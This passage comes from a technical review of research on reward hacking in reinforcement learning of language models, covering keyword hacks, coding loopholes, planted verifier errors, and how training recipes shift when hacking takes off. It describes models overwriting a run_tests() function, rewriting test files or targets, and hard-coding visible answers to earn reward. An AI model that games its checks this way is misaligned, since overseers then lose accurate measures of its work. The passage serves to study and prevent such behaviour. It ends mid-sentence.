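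Training on "Tuesday" shifted the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, as the model moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories that could mention a weekday. Training on "copper" changed almost nothing else, because a copper key fits easily into a forest story. A hack that needs a different kind of response around it may grow more slowly than expected from its baseline.

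Prime Intellect concluded that no hack is rare enough to be safe, but the runs support this only for hacks that the model is likely to sample. Each run drew 12,800 rollouts, so even "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times if training had not made it more common. A hack with a probability of one in a million would probably never have appeared.

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

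### Task difficulty and competing gradients

In a second set of experiments, Prime Intellect asked for short texts that had to satisfy up to nine checks, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The visible reward measured success on those checks, and the hidden reward was 1 if the text contained the word "silver". The training reward was a weighted average of the two. The prompts and the hidden reward stayed the same while the scoring of the visible task changed:

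| Visible task | Visible reward during training | Updates to 50% "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model learned the hack fastest when the visible task was either impossible or already solved. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the gradients of the visible and hidden rewards, meaning the directions in which each reward pushes the weights. Each rollout provides little information, roughly whether it did better or worse than its group. Much of that information is about the task when rollouts differ in visible reward, but when they all get the same visible reward, only the hidden reward distinguishes them.

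GRPO's standardisation would produce this effect. In an invented case with equal weights on the two rewards, a 1% hack rate and a large group, a hack's average advantage is about 10 if the visible reward is the same for every rollout. If the visible reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, the group's total spread is larger and the hack's advantage falls to 4.4. The update then reinforces the hack less than half as strongly, even though its extra reward is unchanged.

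The hack became easier to learn when Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", even though the ban rules out "silver". The ban also excluded many ordinary words, which limited how far the visible reward could rise. Once that reward levelled off, the hidden reward was the only remaining training signal. The hack also took off sooner in the 1-billion-parameter model when the system prompt told it not to write about metals or metallic colours, at update 41 compared with update 64 with no system prompt. The prohibition may have made related words, including "silver", more likely from the start.

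Wong and colleagues found that an easier coding dataset slowed hacking and reduced its final rate, which seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's result. However, their model was still improving at the task, whereas Prime Intellect's easiest tasks left nothing to learn. The two results are consistent if hacking depends on how much the model can still gain by honest work.

Prime Intellect also tracked the variance of the hidden reward between rollouts. In every run that hacked, this variance peaked within two updates of takeoff, when 34% to 58% of responses contained "silver". This is expected because a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50%, and Prime Intellect defined takeoff as crossing 50%. The peak therefore marks t50 but gives no early warning of it.

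### When correctness falls while reward rises

The growth laws compare a hack with all other responses combined, so they do not show whether the hack replaces wrong answers or correct ones. Gold reward falls only if it replaces correct ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin analysed this question in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* using gradient flow, an idealised model of training with infinitely small, noise-free steps. They assumed that the verifier, the program that scores responses, accepts every correct answer and also some incorrect ones, the hacks.

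Let p now be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). Writing p′ and q′ for the rates of change, correctness falls when

p · q′ > (1 − q) · p′

The right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks. In the invented run in the table of onset criteria, acceptance rose from 44% to 53% between updates 60 and 80. This increase added about 8 points of correctness, while the shift towards hacks removed 5. Between updates 100 and 120, the gain was 5 points and the loss was 11, so correctness fell from 40% to 34% while the proxy reward kept rising.

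What makes q grow? For each group of responses, let s be the direction in weight space that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest: s_G for correct answers, s_H for hacks and s_N for rejected answers. The odds of a hack against a correct answer have a logarithm that changes at the rate

p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The first term in the bracket, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. For example, training a model to pay closer attention to the visible tests could help it solve problems, but help it even more to copy the expected outputs. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses.

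When hacks are rare, q is close to zero and the outcome depends on leakage. For example, if each group is a single response with its own logit, leakage is −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the bracket becomes 2q − 1. Hacks then gain on correct answers only if they are already more common. A rare hack that earns no more reward than an honest solution can overtake it only if the model's shared weights produce positive leakage, or if honest solutions fail on many prompts where the hack works.

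In the paper's simulations, the change in correctness depended on what share of the accepted responses were hacks at the start. Each simulation began with two-thirds of responses accepted. When half of the accepted responses were hacks, correctness fell from the beginning. When 30% were hacks, it rose and then fell. When 10% were hacks, correctness and reward both rose throughout the simulation.

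The next experiment used GRPO to train a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace six digits according to a rule, which gives a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds with two prompts and eight responses per prompt, or 320 samples in total, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

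| Share of test responses | Before GRPO | After 320 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks | 39.1% | 97.2% |

All five runs with different random seeds moved in the same directions. The collapse was this fast partly because hacks already outnumbered correct answers, so the run skipped discovery and the slow early stage of amplification. The result is evidence about how quickly training can amplify a common hack, but provides little evidence about a rare one.

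Checking a sample of accepted responses for correctness and training against the hacks this revealed reversed the outcome for the same starting model. When a quarter of accepted responses were checked, about 72 per run, correctness rose to 95.2%.

### Hacks seeded by a trace of bad data

A hack's baseline depends on all of the model's training before reinforcement learning, including training on another model's outputs. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how little contamination is enough to raise it. Their task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it could earn the proxy reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passed.

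Researchers first applied GRPO directly to eight models, and only two learned to hack. They then prepared the resistant models with 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2%) that passed by cheating.

After this preparation the models' hacking rate was still near zero, but several began to exploit the loophole within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. The rate peaked at 80–90% during training in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. With the same preparation, Llama 3.1 8B almost never hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

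When the researchers removed the cheating solutions and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition they tried. The cheating solutions therefore caused this model's hacking.

In a further experiment, the researchers fixed the preparation data at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. In all three models tested, hacking rose most slowly with 5%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of hacks changed only the timing, as a growth law would predict, and every version ended near 80%. In the two Qwen models, the 5% version also levelled off lower, at about 19% in one and 40% in the other, compared with roughly 45–52% for the higher shares. None of the growth laws above predicts such a plateau, because under all of them a rewarded hack rises towards 100%.

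The share of hacks mattered more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% after seeing about 190 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but reached about 80% after seeing 100 among 2,000. Diluting the hacks with honest solutions presumably gave the model a lower baseline.

The contamination also determined which hack became dominant. Qwen2.5-7B, prepared on the contaminated data, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. Both hacks earned full reward in both models, so the results are consistent with each model settling on the hack that was more likely at the start of reinforcement learning.

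Given these results, it makes sense to measure the baseline hack rate before training, but this is hard to do. EleutherAI points out that many different strings can carry out the same hack, so a search that misses the most likely ones can badly underestimate the rate. Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking also depends on the training recipe and on chance events during training, so even an exact baseline would not be enough to predict the onset.

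## What happened when learning rate, rollouts and prompt order were varied?

In Prime Intellect's keyword runs, the baseline hack rate varied while the recipe stayed fixed. Deng and colleagues instead trained the same models under many recipes and found that t50 varied widely. More rollouts per prompt made t50 earlier, as did putting the easy problems first. A lower learning rate seems to have kept runs from reaching t50 at all. Four prompt orders chosen to delay hacking nearly doubled the time to onset.

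### 325 runs with two planted loopholes

The data come from 325 GRPO runs under 33 settings, totaling 75,399 updates and about 9,000 hours on A100 GPUs. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They trained low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

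The reward was

r = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [the code passes the full tests or the loophole check]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. An honest solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5, while a wrong program that compiles earns 0.5. The hack therefore has no advantage on a problem that the model always solves, and pays best on the problems it usually fails.

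Most of the runs (305) used the overwrite loophole, with 992 problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but does not show the function. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the loophole check runs that version. The other 20 runs used the lazy loophole, with 950 problems. Their prompt asks for minimalist code that passes the visible examples, and the loophole check runs only those examples, so a program can pass by storing the answers.

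A program counts as an overwrite hack if it passes its own run_tests() but fails the full tests, or if its run_tests() is harmful, meaning that it accepts a placeholder program that returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or checks strictly less than the full tests. Programs that solve the problem but also write a harmful run_tests() count too, so training can reach t50 while many programs still work. *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 study of the same loophole in the same 4-billion-parameter model, found that 79% of responses hacked after training and another 14% gave a correct answer but also defined an evaluation function. The lazy label is stricter, since a hack must pass every visible example and fail every other test.

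Deng and colleagues varied these settings:

| Setting | Default | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rollouts per prompt | 16 | 8, 32, 64 |
| Prompts per update | 16 | 8 |
| KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Prompt order | Random | Easy first, hack-prone first, hack-prone last, four designed orders |

The learning rate rises over the first ten updates and then falls along a cosine curve. The main test used eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model, with ten runs each. Two had random prompt orders, three had sorted orders, two had 32 or 64 rollouts per prompt, and one had a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. None changed the KL penalty.

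### A simulator fitted to small runs

SimHack is a program that learns from a few small runs how hacking spreads between problems, then simulates recipes that nobody has run. It works as follows:

1. The researchers sample 1,024 responses to each overwrite problem from the starting model (256 for lazy problems) and record what share are correct, hacks or neither.
2. For each problem, the simulator computes two logits: the logarithm of the ratio of correct to other responses, and the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to other responses. To these it adds an offset Δ, which starts at zero and contains everything that training changes.
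3. For each update, it takes the next batch of problems in the recipe's order, draws rollouts at random from their current probabilities and turns the rewards into advantages as GRPO does.
4. The drawn hacks and correct answers change the offsets of all problems, including those outside the batch.
5. The new offsets give new probabilities, and the simulator goes back to step 3.

Without a smoothing term that spreads each change over several updates, the rule in step 4 is

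Δ_new = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb

η is the learning rate relative to that of the runs that supplied the data. The term b shifts a problem's logits by an amount that does not depend on how far they have already moved, and A strengthens or weakens the movement so far. The simulator calculates both from the batch's advantages and from learned values for how strongly a hack or correct answer on one problem affects another. With 992 problems there are nearly a million pairs of problems, so the simulator learns one short list of numbers for how each problem affects others and another for how others affect it, then combines them.

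Deng and colleagues fitted these values to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same random order. To predict the larger model, they kept the fitted values and replaced only the starting shares, which assumes that hacking spreads between problems in the same way in both models. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. Step 1 also requires sampling about a million responses, the same number that 20 default runs of 200 updates generate, but it needs no weight updates and has to happen only once per starting model.

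The simulator uses the learning rate only as a multiplier, and the number of rollouts affects the results only through the random draws. The simulator does not include the KL penalty.

### How much runs of the same recipe differ

As a baseline, Deng and colleagues split the ten real runs of each recipe into two groups of five and used one group's median t50 to predict the other's. They repeated this with 100 random splits. The table compares the relative errors with SimHack's.

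| Recipe | SimHack's error | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order, seed 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, seed 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

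SimHack also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real medians, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

The right-hand column shows how much median t50 varies by chance. Two groups of five runs with identical settings differed in median t50 by almost 25% on average, and by more than 40% for two recipes. Comparing recipes using one run each could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

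SimHack's average error is about as low as this test allows. Whatever date it predicts, its distances from the two groups' medians must add up to at least the 23.5% gap between them, so its average error must be at least roughly half that, or 11.8%. Most of the remaining error therefore probably reflects the spread of the real runs.

SimHack predicted early onsets much less well, and these matter more to a cautious developer. Deng and colleagues also scored its estimate of the 20th percentile, the update by which a fifth of runs have reached t50, and penalised overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates. The average penalty was 0.079 for SimHack and 0.083 for five real runs. SimHack did worse than the real runs on three of the seven recipes with non-zero errors.

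Part of the spread comes from when the model first tries to hack. In *Steering RL Training*, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses, which is about one attempt every four updates at 256 samples per update. The first attempt would come within half an update in the earliest tenth of runs and after more than ten updates in the latest tenth. That difference is small compared with the 80 to 100 updates a run takes to start hacking, so chance must also affect early amplification, when a few rollouts determine the direction of each update.

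*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how large this effect can be for a rare honest behaviour. A model of about a billion parameters was learning grade-school maths from prompts that contained only the question. At first, only 0.23% of its answers earned a reward, or about 0.6 of the 256 answers in each update. After 80 updates, one run had reached 8.9% accuracy and was still improving, while another with a different random seed was at 1.3%.

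### Did a lower learning rate prevent hacking?

The prediction error is exactly zero for the runs at 3 × 10⁻⁵ but substantial for every other recipe, probably because the runs at 3 × 10⁻⁵ never reached t50. Deng and colleagues record the final update as t50 for such runs, so if nearly all the real and simulated runs stayed below 50%, every median equals the run length and the error is zero.

The errors for the 20th percentile are also exactly zero, which further supports this explanation. If one of the ten real runs had reached t50 early, it would have been in the tested group in about half of the random splits and would normally have lowered that group's 20th percentile. At least nine of the ten runs must have stayed below 50%, and probably all ten did.

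The recipe therefore tests whether SimHack can predict that a run will not reach t50, but not whether it can predict when onset occurs. Without this recipe, the average error rises to 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs. If both methods always ranked it last, the rank correlations without it would be about 0.78 and 0.50. SimHack still does better on both measures, but its overall error of 11.3% slightly understates its error in predicting onset times.

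Runs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ may have ended before hacking could begin, so the result does not show that this rate is safe. In *Steering RL Training*, runs with the default settings and 200 updates began to hack after about 80 to 100 updates, with onset defined as the point where hacks outnumber correct answers. If the learning rate changes only the speed of training, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates so far. Under the cosine schedule, a default run then makes about 70% of its total progress by update 80, while a run at 3 × 10⁻⁵ makes only 43% of that total by its last update. The slower run would end well before onset even if hacking were as inevitable as at the default rate. The larger model's overwrite runs also averaged only 193 updates.

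A lower learning rate can also slow learning of the intended task. In the maths experiments of *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, accuracy after 80 updates was 45.4% and still rising with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 52.6% with 10⁻⁵. With the highest rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy reached 47.8% at update 30 and then fell to 37.2%. Comparing the hack rates of two learning rates at the same update therefore unfairly favours the lower one unless the comparison includes how much of the task each model has learned.

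### More rollouts: earlier in updates, probably later in samples

Deng and colleagues found that increasing the number of rollouts per prompt can lead to an earlier t50, which they attribute to a better chance of finding rare hacks. They measured onset in updates. Because they kept 16 prompts per update, doubling the rollouts per prompt also doubled the samples per update.

They plot the medians without stating them in the text, but a default run gives a sense of scale. Take an onset at update 90, the middle of the range in *Steering RL Training*. The run has used 23,040 samples by then. With more rollouts, it uses up the same number of samples much sooner:

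| Rollouts per prompt | Samples per update | Update at which the run has used 23,040 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 90 |
| 32 | 512 | 45 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 22.5 |

Measured in samples, onset would come earlier with 64 rollouts only if t50 were reached by update 22, just 12 updates after the learning rate reaches its full value.

SimHack's update rule suggests a smaller shift. It averages the signal over a prompt's rollouts, so a lone hack among G rollouts contributes √(G − 1)/G. When hacks are very rare, the chance that a group contains one is proportional to G, so the expected contribution is proportional to √(G − 1). Going from 16 to 64 rollouts therefore increases it by a factor of about two at most, and once most groups contain a hack, group size hardly matters. At twice the speed, the example run would reach t50 at about update 44, after 45,000 samples. So the direction probably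 changes, and with more rollouts per prompt, hacking begins after fewer updates but more samples. This is inferred from the simulator's rule and a typical onset, not measured.

In the main test, the recipes with 32 and 64 rollouts used a different random prompt order from the two recipes with 16 rollouts at the same learning rate. Prompt order also affects onset, which further complicates the comparison.

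*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way, though in a different setting. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with language models as judges. Some judges accepted empty answers such as a lone "{". Before training, they calculated each exploit's exposure, the number of rewarded examples expected per update. The number of updates before onset was roughly proportional to 1/exposure, and by onset the model had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the exploit.

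Every run in the study used 256 samples per update, so the result fits two explanations equally well. If onset requires a certain number of rewarded hacks, it would come after the same number of samples whatever the batch size. Onset could instead depend on the share of each batch that consists of rewarded hacks, and then a larger batch would not make it earlier.

### Changing the order of the prompts

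Changing the prompt order adds no computation. Deng and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the starting model solved them, and by how often it hacked them. Starting with the easy problems, a common choice in reinforcement learning, led to earlier onset of hacking than many of the other orders. They attribute this to the difficult problems arriving together late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

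Two other studies support the idea that models hack more when problems are hard. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B nearly the same loophole on LeetCode problems. When they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini solved them honestly throughout, but Llama still learned to hack. They then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, testing limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over in both models.

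Lyu and colleagues compared hard maths problems, which the starting model solved in one or two of eight attempts, with easy ones that it solved in five to seven. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit took off on the hard problems only, and in none did one take off on the easy problems only. On hard problems the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the early responses, so each accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted almost two-thirds, so the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

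These results explain why a block of hard problems makes hacking more likely, but not why an easy-first run should hack earlier than a randomly ordered one, since the easy problems at the start ought to delay hacking. Part of the reason may be that a pass through the data is short. At 16 problems per update, 992 problems take only 62 updates, so an easy-first run reaches its hardest problems shortly before update 62, while the default runs in *Steering RL Training* took 80 to 100 updates to start hacking.

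Deng and colleagues used the simulator to look for safer orders. They picked four hand-designed orders using only its predictions, which avoids the bias of picking the best of many noisy runs. They then trained real models with these orders and compared the results with those from a random order and three sorted ones. Onset came 96.6% later on average under the designed orders. The real delay may be larger, because a run that never reached t50 was counted as reaching it at the end. If all the runs were equally long, this rule also implies that average onset under the four comparison orders came within the first 51% of the run.

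The delay did not make the models worse at the task. If training had stopped at onset, the models trained with the designed orders would have written correct programs without hacking 4.7% more often, in relative terms, than those trained with the others. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

The simulator also ranks problems by how strongly a hack on one raises the tendency to hack on others. In the lazy runs, the top-ranked response was to a problem about colouring a grid. The program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. Among programs that passed only the visible examples, such hard-coding was much rarer than ordinary mistakes, but it eventually dominated training, so a developer who looked only for the most frequent flaw would have removed the wrong problems.

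### One model family and one kind of task

Every run in the SimHack study used a Qwen3 model, and onset can come at a very different time in another model family. Wu and Tang used almost the same recipe as the SimHack default, with a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, the same KL penalty and the same rewards. Successful hacking took over in both of their models starting around update 25, across five random seeds per model. These models tried to rewrite the tests from the first update, mostly without success, whereas Qwen3-4B almost never tried before training.

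Fine-tuning experiments by EleutherAI suggest that the model families also differ in how readily hacking spreads to new kinds of exploit. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS 20B used new kinds without being asked to in about 25% of cases, and Qwen3 32B in fewer than 5%. SimHack's learned values describe this kind of spread, so values fitted to a small Qwen3 model may not suit a GPT-OSS model, even though they worked for a larger Qwen3 model.

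The tasks were also narrow. Nearly all the runs involved one loophole in short programming problems, and the lazy loophole has data for only one setting per model. SimHack also needs a reliable label for every hack, both in the runs it learns from and in the starting model's responses, so it can estimate when an exploit will take over only if the labels cover that exploit.

The learning rates are specific to low-rank adapters, and the default is 70 times the rate in *DeepSeekMath*. The direction of each effect is more likely to carry over to other kinds of training than the exact time when reward hacking began.

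## Why do learning rate and batch size change more than the speed?

In the simplest account, the learning rate sets the speed of training and nothing else. Under gradient flow, the weights θ move at every moment in the direction that raises the expected proxy reward J fastest:

dθ/dτ = ∇J(θ)

Here τ is training time and ∇J is the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of that rise. One update with learning rate η changes the weights by η∇J, so k small updates cover a training time of kη. If hacking begins at time τ*, it begins after about τ*/η updates, and halving the learning rate doubles that number. The peak of gold reward and the final hack rate stay the same, because the model passes through the same states at half the pace. Deng and colleagues build this assumption into their simulator.

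Unlike gradient flow, real training takes steps of finite size, estimates each gradient from a random batch, and usually rescales the gradients in its optimiser, the rule that turns them into weight changes. Any of these differences could change which behaviour comes to dominate, as well as when.

### A multiplication task with planted hacks

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested the learning rate on a task small enough to compute exactly. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) with only 101,706 weights had to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9. The model answered each of the 64 possible prompts with one of the 100 two-digit strings.

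On each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong string that was not the right answer to any of the 64 problems. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from a different string for each prompt, like a badly written test for a single problem, to one string for all 64, like a loophole in the program that runs every test. The verifier had the same error rate in every version, accepting 1 wrong answer in 99.

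After some supervised training, the model was correct 44.1% of the time, and 12.8% of its accepted answers were hacks, averaged over prompts. Reinforcement learning then ran for 400 updates at five learning rates, with ten random seeds per setting. Most runs used the exact gradient, computed from the probabilities of all 100 answers, so random batches cannot explain the differences between learning rates in those runs.

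The outcome measure is drift, the change in the share of accepted answers that are hacks from the start of reinforcement learning to the end. If every update multiplied the probabilities of all accepted answers to a prompt by the same factor, as natural policy gradient does in the simple softmax case, the ratio of hacks to correct answers would stay the same and drift would be zero at any learning rate.

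### How prompts that share weights affect one another

Suppose the verifier accepts both 56 and 97 as answers to 7 × 8. Let V be the pass rate, the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a given prompt. On 7 × 8, the answer 97 has an advantage of 1 − V, so the update makes it more likely. The same weights produce the answers to the other prompts, so 97 also becomes more likely there. On a prompt where the verifier rejects 97, its advantage is −V, and that prompt's contribution to the update makes 97 less likely everywhere, including on 7 × 8.

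If a fraction u of the prompts accepts 97, the model is equally likely to give it on every prompt, and all prompts influence one another equally, the pushes add up to a positive constant times

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

So training makes the hack more common when the share of prompts that accept it is larger than the pass rate, V. V started at 0.475 in this experiment, so training would discourage a hack that works on a quarter of the prompts from the beginning. Because V rises as the model improves, a hack that works on 70% of the prompts could become more common early in training and less common later. Training always encourages a hack that works on every prompt.

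A real model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer on some prompts than on others. The rule therefore has to use the share of that answer's probability that falls on prompts that accept it, weighted by how strongly the prompts influence one another. This version of the rule correctly predicted the direction of other prompts' combined influence in 93% of cases when the researchers averaged over prompts, but in only 70% of cases for individual prompts. The formula leaves out other influences between prompts, which were about as large as the one it includes.

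To check that shared weights were the cause, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer. The number of prompts that accepted the hack then made almost no difference to the drift. Even when all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong string, the copies finished with 95.9% of their answers correct.

### What changed with the learning rate

The table gives the average drift for the original model with shared weights. The last column is the final proxy reward when all prompts accept the same hack. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) only multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, while Adam also rescales it for each weight, so their learning rates are not comparable. The sampled GRPO runs used Adam and estimated the gradient from eight rollouts per prompt instead of computing it exactly.

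| Training method | Learning rate | Drift, each hack works on one prompt | Drift, one hack works on all prompts | Final proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, exact gradient | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| | 10⁻³ | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| | 3 × 10⁻³ | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| | 10⁻² | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| | 3 × 10⁻² | +0.331 | +0.651 | 0.319 |
| Sampled GRPO | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | −0.102 | −0.032 | 0.996 |
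| | 10⁻³ | −0.098 | +0.623 | 0.998 |
| | 3 × 10⁻³ | −0.077 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| Plain SGD | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 | 0.987 |
| | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 | 0.906 |
| | 3 | +0.274 | +0.299 | 0.119 |

With Adam and the exact gradient, hacks that work on a single prompt became rarer in all ten seeds at the three lowest learning rates and more common in all ten at the two highest. For the hack that works everywhere, the drift of +0.028 at a learning rate of 10⁻³ can't be distinguished from zero, because the final hack share ranged from 2% to 56% across seeds. At 3 × 10⁻³, the hack share rose in every seed, by 60 percentage points on average.

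A change of speed alone cannot produce this pattern. The run at 3 × 10⁻⁴ ended with a proxy reward of 0.997, so an accepted answer had an advantage of only 0.003 and further gradient flow would change the model very little. If the higher rates had taken the same path faster, they would have ended near the same drift of −0.051. Speed cannot explain the effect on onset either. At 10⁻³, nine of the ten seeds finished with hacks below half of accepted answers, so converting updates to training time cannot give them a t50.

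The proxy reward reached 1.000 at Adam learning rates of 10⁻³, 3 × 10⁻³ and 10⁻², while the drift rose from +0.028 to +0.869. A developer could not have detected this increase from the proxy reward.

At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the hack that works everywhere drifted more under sampled GRPO (+0.623) than with the exact gradient (+0.028). The sampled runs also divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, so either the sampling noise or the division could be responsible.

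The learning rate also changed how much the choice of verifier repair affected accuracy. The researchers started from a model with one shared hack and one separate hack per prompt, then removed either the shared hack or all the separate ones. Either repair stopped the verifier from accepting 64 wrong answers. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, removing the shared hack left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the separate ones. At 3 × 10⁻³, the gap was 38 points.

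The hacks in these experiments were planted before reinforcement learning, so the results provide no evidence about how models discover hacks. The planted hack, a wrong two-digit string, is much simpler than a program that rewrites its tests. Gradient flow may also predict the direction of change well when hacks already dominate. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, sampled GRPO with a variant of Adam produced the rise in reward and fall in correctness that gradient flow allows. The same happened from a second starting mixture, in which hacks made up 61% of accepted answers. Correctness there fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

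### What Adam does to a rare hack

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square. It then changes the weight by

η · m/√v

If the gradient keeps the same sign, m/√v stays near 1 and the weight moves by about η per update, however small the gradient is.

Adam helps a rare hack that competes with a common correct answer. Suppose each answer has its own logit, and the correct answer has a probability of 40% and the hack 3%. Both earn full reward, so they have the same advantage. Plain SGD moves each logit in proportion to the answer's probability, so the correct answer's logit rises about 13 times as fast and the gap between them grows. Adam moves both logits by about the learning rate η, so the gap stays roughly the same.

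The control runs of Li, Pandey and Chen fit this explanation. They replaced the transformer with a table that gives each prompt its own parameters, so that prompts could not influence one another. With SGD, the hack share fell at all three learning rates, by between 0.017 and 0.077. With Adam, it barely changed at the two lowest rates and rose by 0.020, 0.110 and 0.161 at the next three. Part of the learning rate's effect therefore did not depend on shared weights.

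Adam probably also held back the shared hack, which works on every prompt. Under SGD, all 64 prompts contribute to a large gradient toward this hack, while the gradient toward each correct answer comes mostly from its own prompt. In the SGD runs, the shared hack replaced correct answers entirely. Adam evens out differences in gradient size, which would explain why the same hack hardly grew at Adam's lower learning rates.

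### Discovery and amplification in larger batches

Batch size acts differently on the two stages of a hack's growth. Discovery depends only on how many rollouts the model has produced. If each rollout contains the hack with probability 0.1%, a batch of 256 contains at least one with probability

1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ = 23%

and a batch of 1,024 with probability 64%. The first hack appears after about 1,000 samples on average either way. Training can use it only when the batch is complete, which takes about 1,130 samples on average with the smaller batch and 1,600 with the larger one. A larger batch therefore speeds up discovery in updates but slightly delays its first effect in samples.

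Amplification depends on how strongly each update reinforces the hack. Take a GRPO group of G rollouts in which one hack earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the hack's advantage is

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

As in SimHack's update rule, the expected push per update towards a rare hack of probability p is then about p√(G − 1), where G is the number of rollouts per prompt. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt therefore roughly doubles the push but takes four times as many samples.

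Adding more prompts at the same group size does not change the expected push, because the update averages over prompts as well. It only makes the push less random. The table compares three ways to spend 1,024 samples on a hack with a probability of 0.1%, at the same learning rate and before Adam rescales the gradient:

| Arrangement | Updates | Push per update | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 prompts × 16 rollouts | 4 | 0.0039 | 0.0155 |
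| 16 prompts × 64 rollouts | 1 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |
| 64 prompts × 16 rollouts | 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |

Many small updates reinforce the hack more per sample than fewer, larger ones. The hack also becomes slightly more common after each small update, which widens the gap.

A hack has an advantage of √(G − 1) only when it is the only success in its group. If k of the G rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). On a prompt that the model solves about half the time, this is about 1 for any group size. More rollouts per prompt therefore strengthen the push towards a hack mainly on problems that the model nearly always fails.

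### Gradient noise and the largest useful batch

The effect of a larger batch on ordinary learning has a well-developed theory. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

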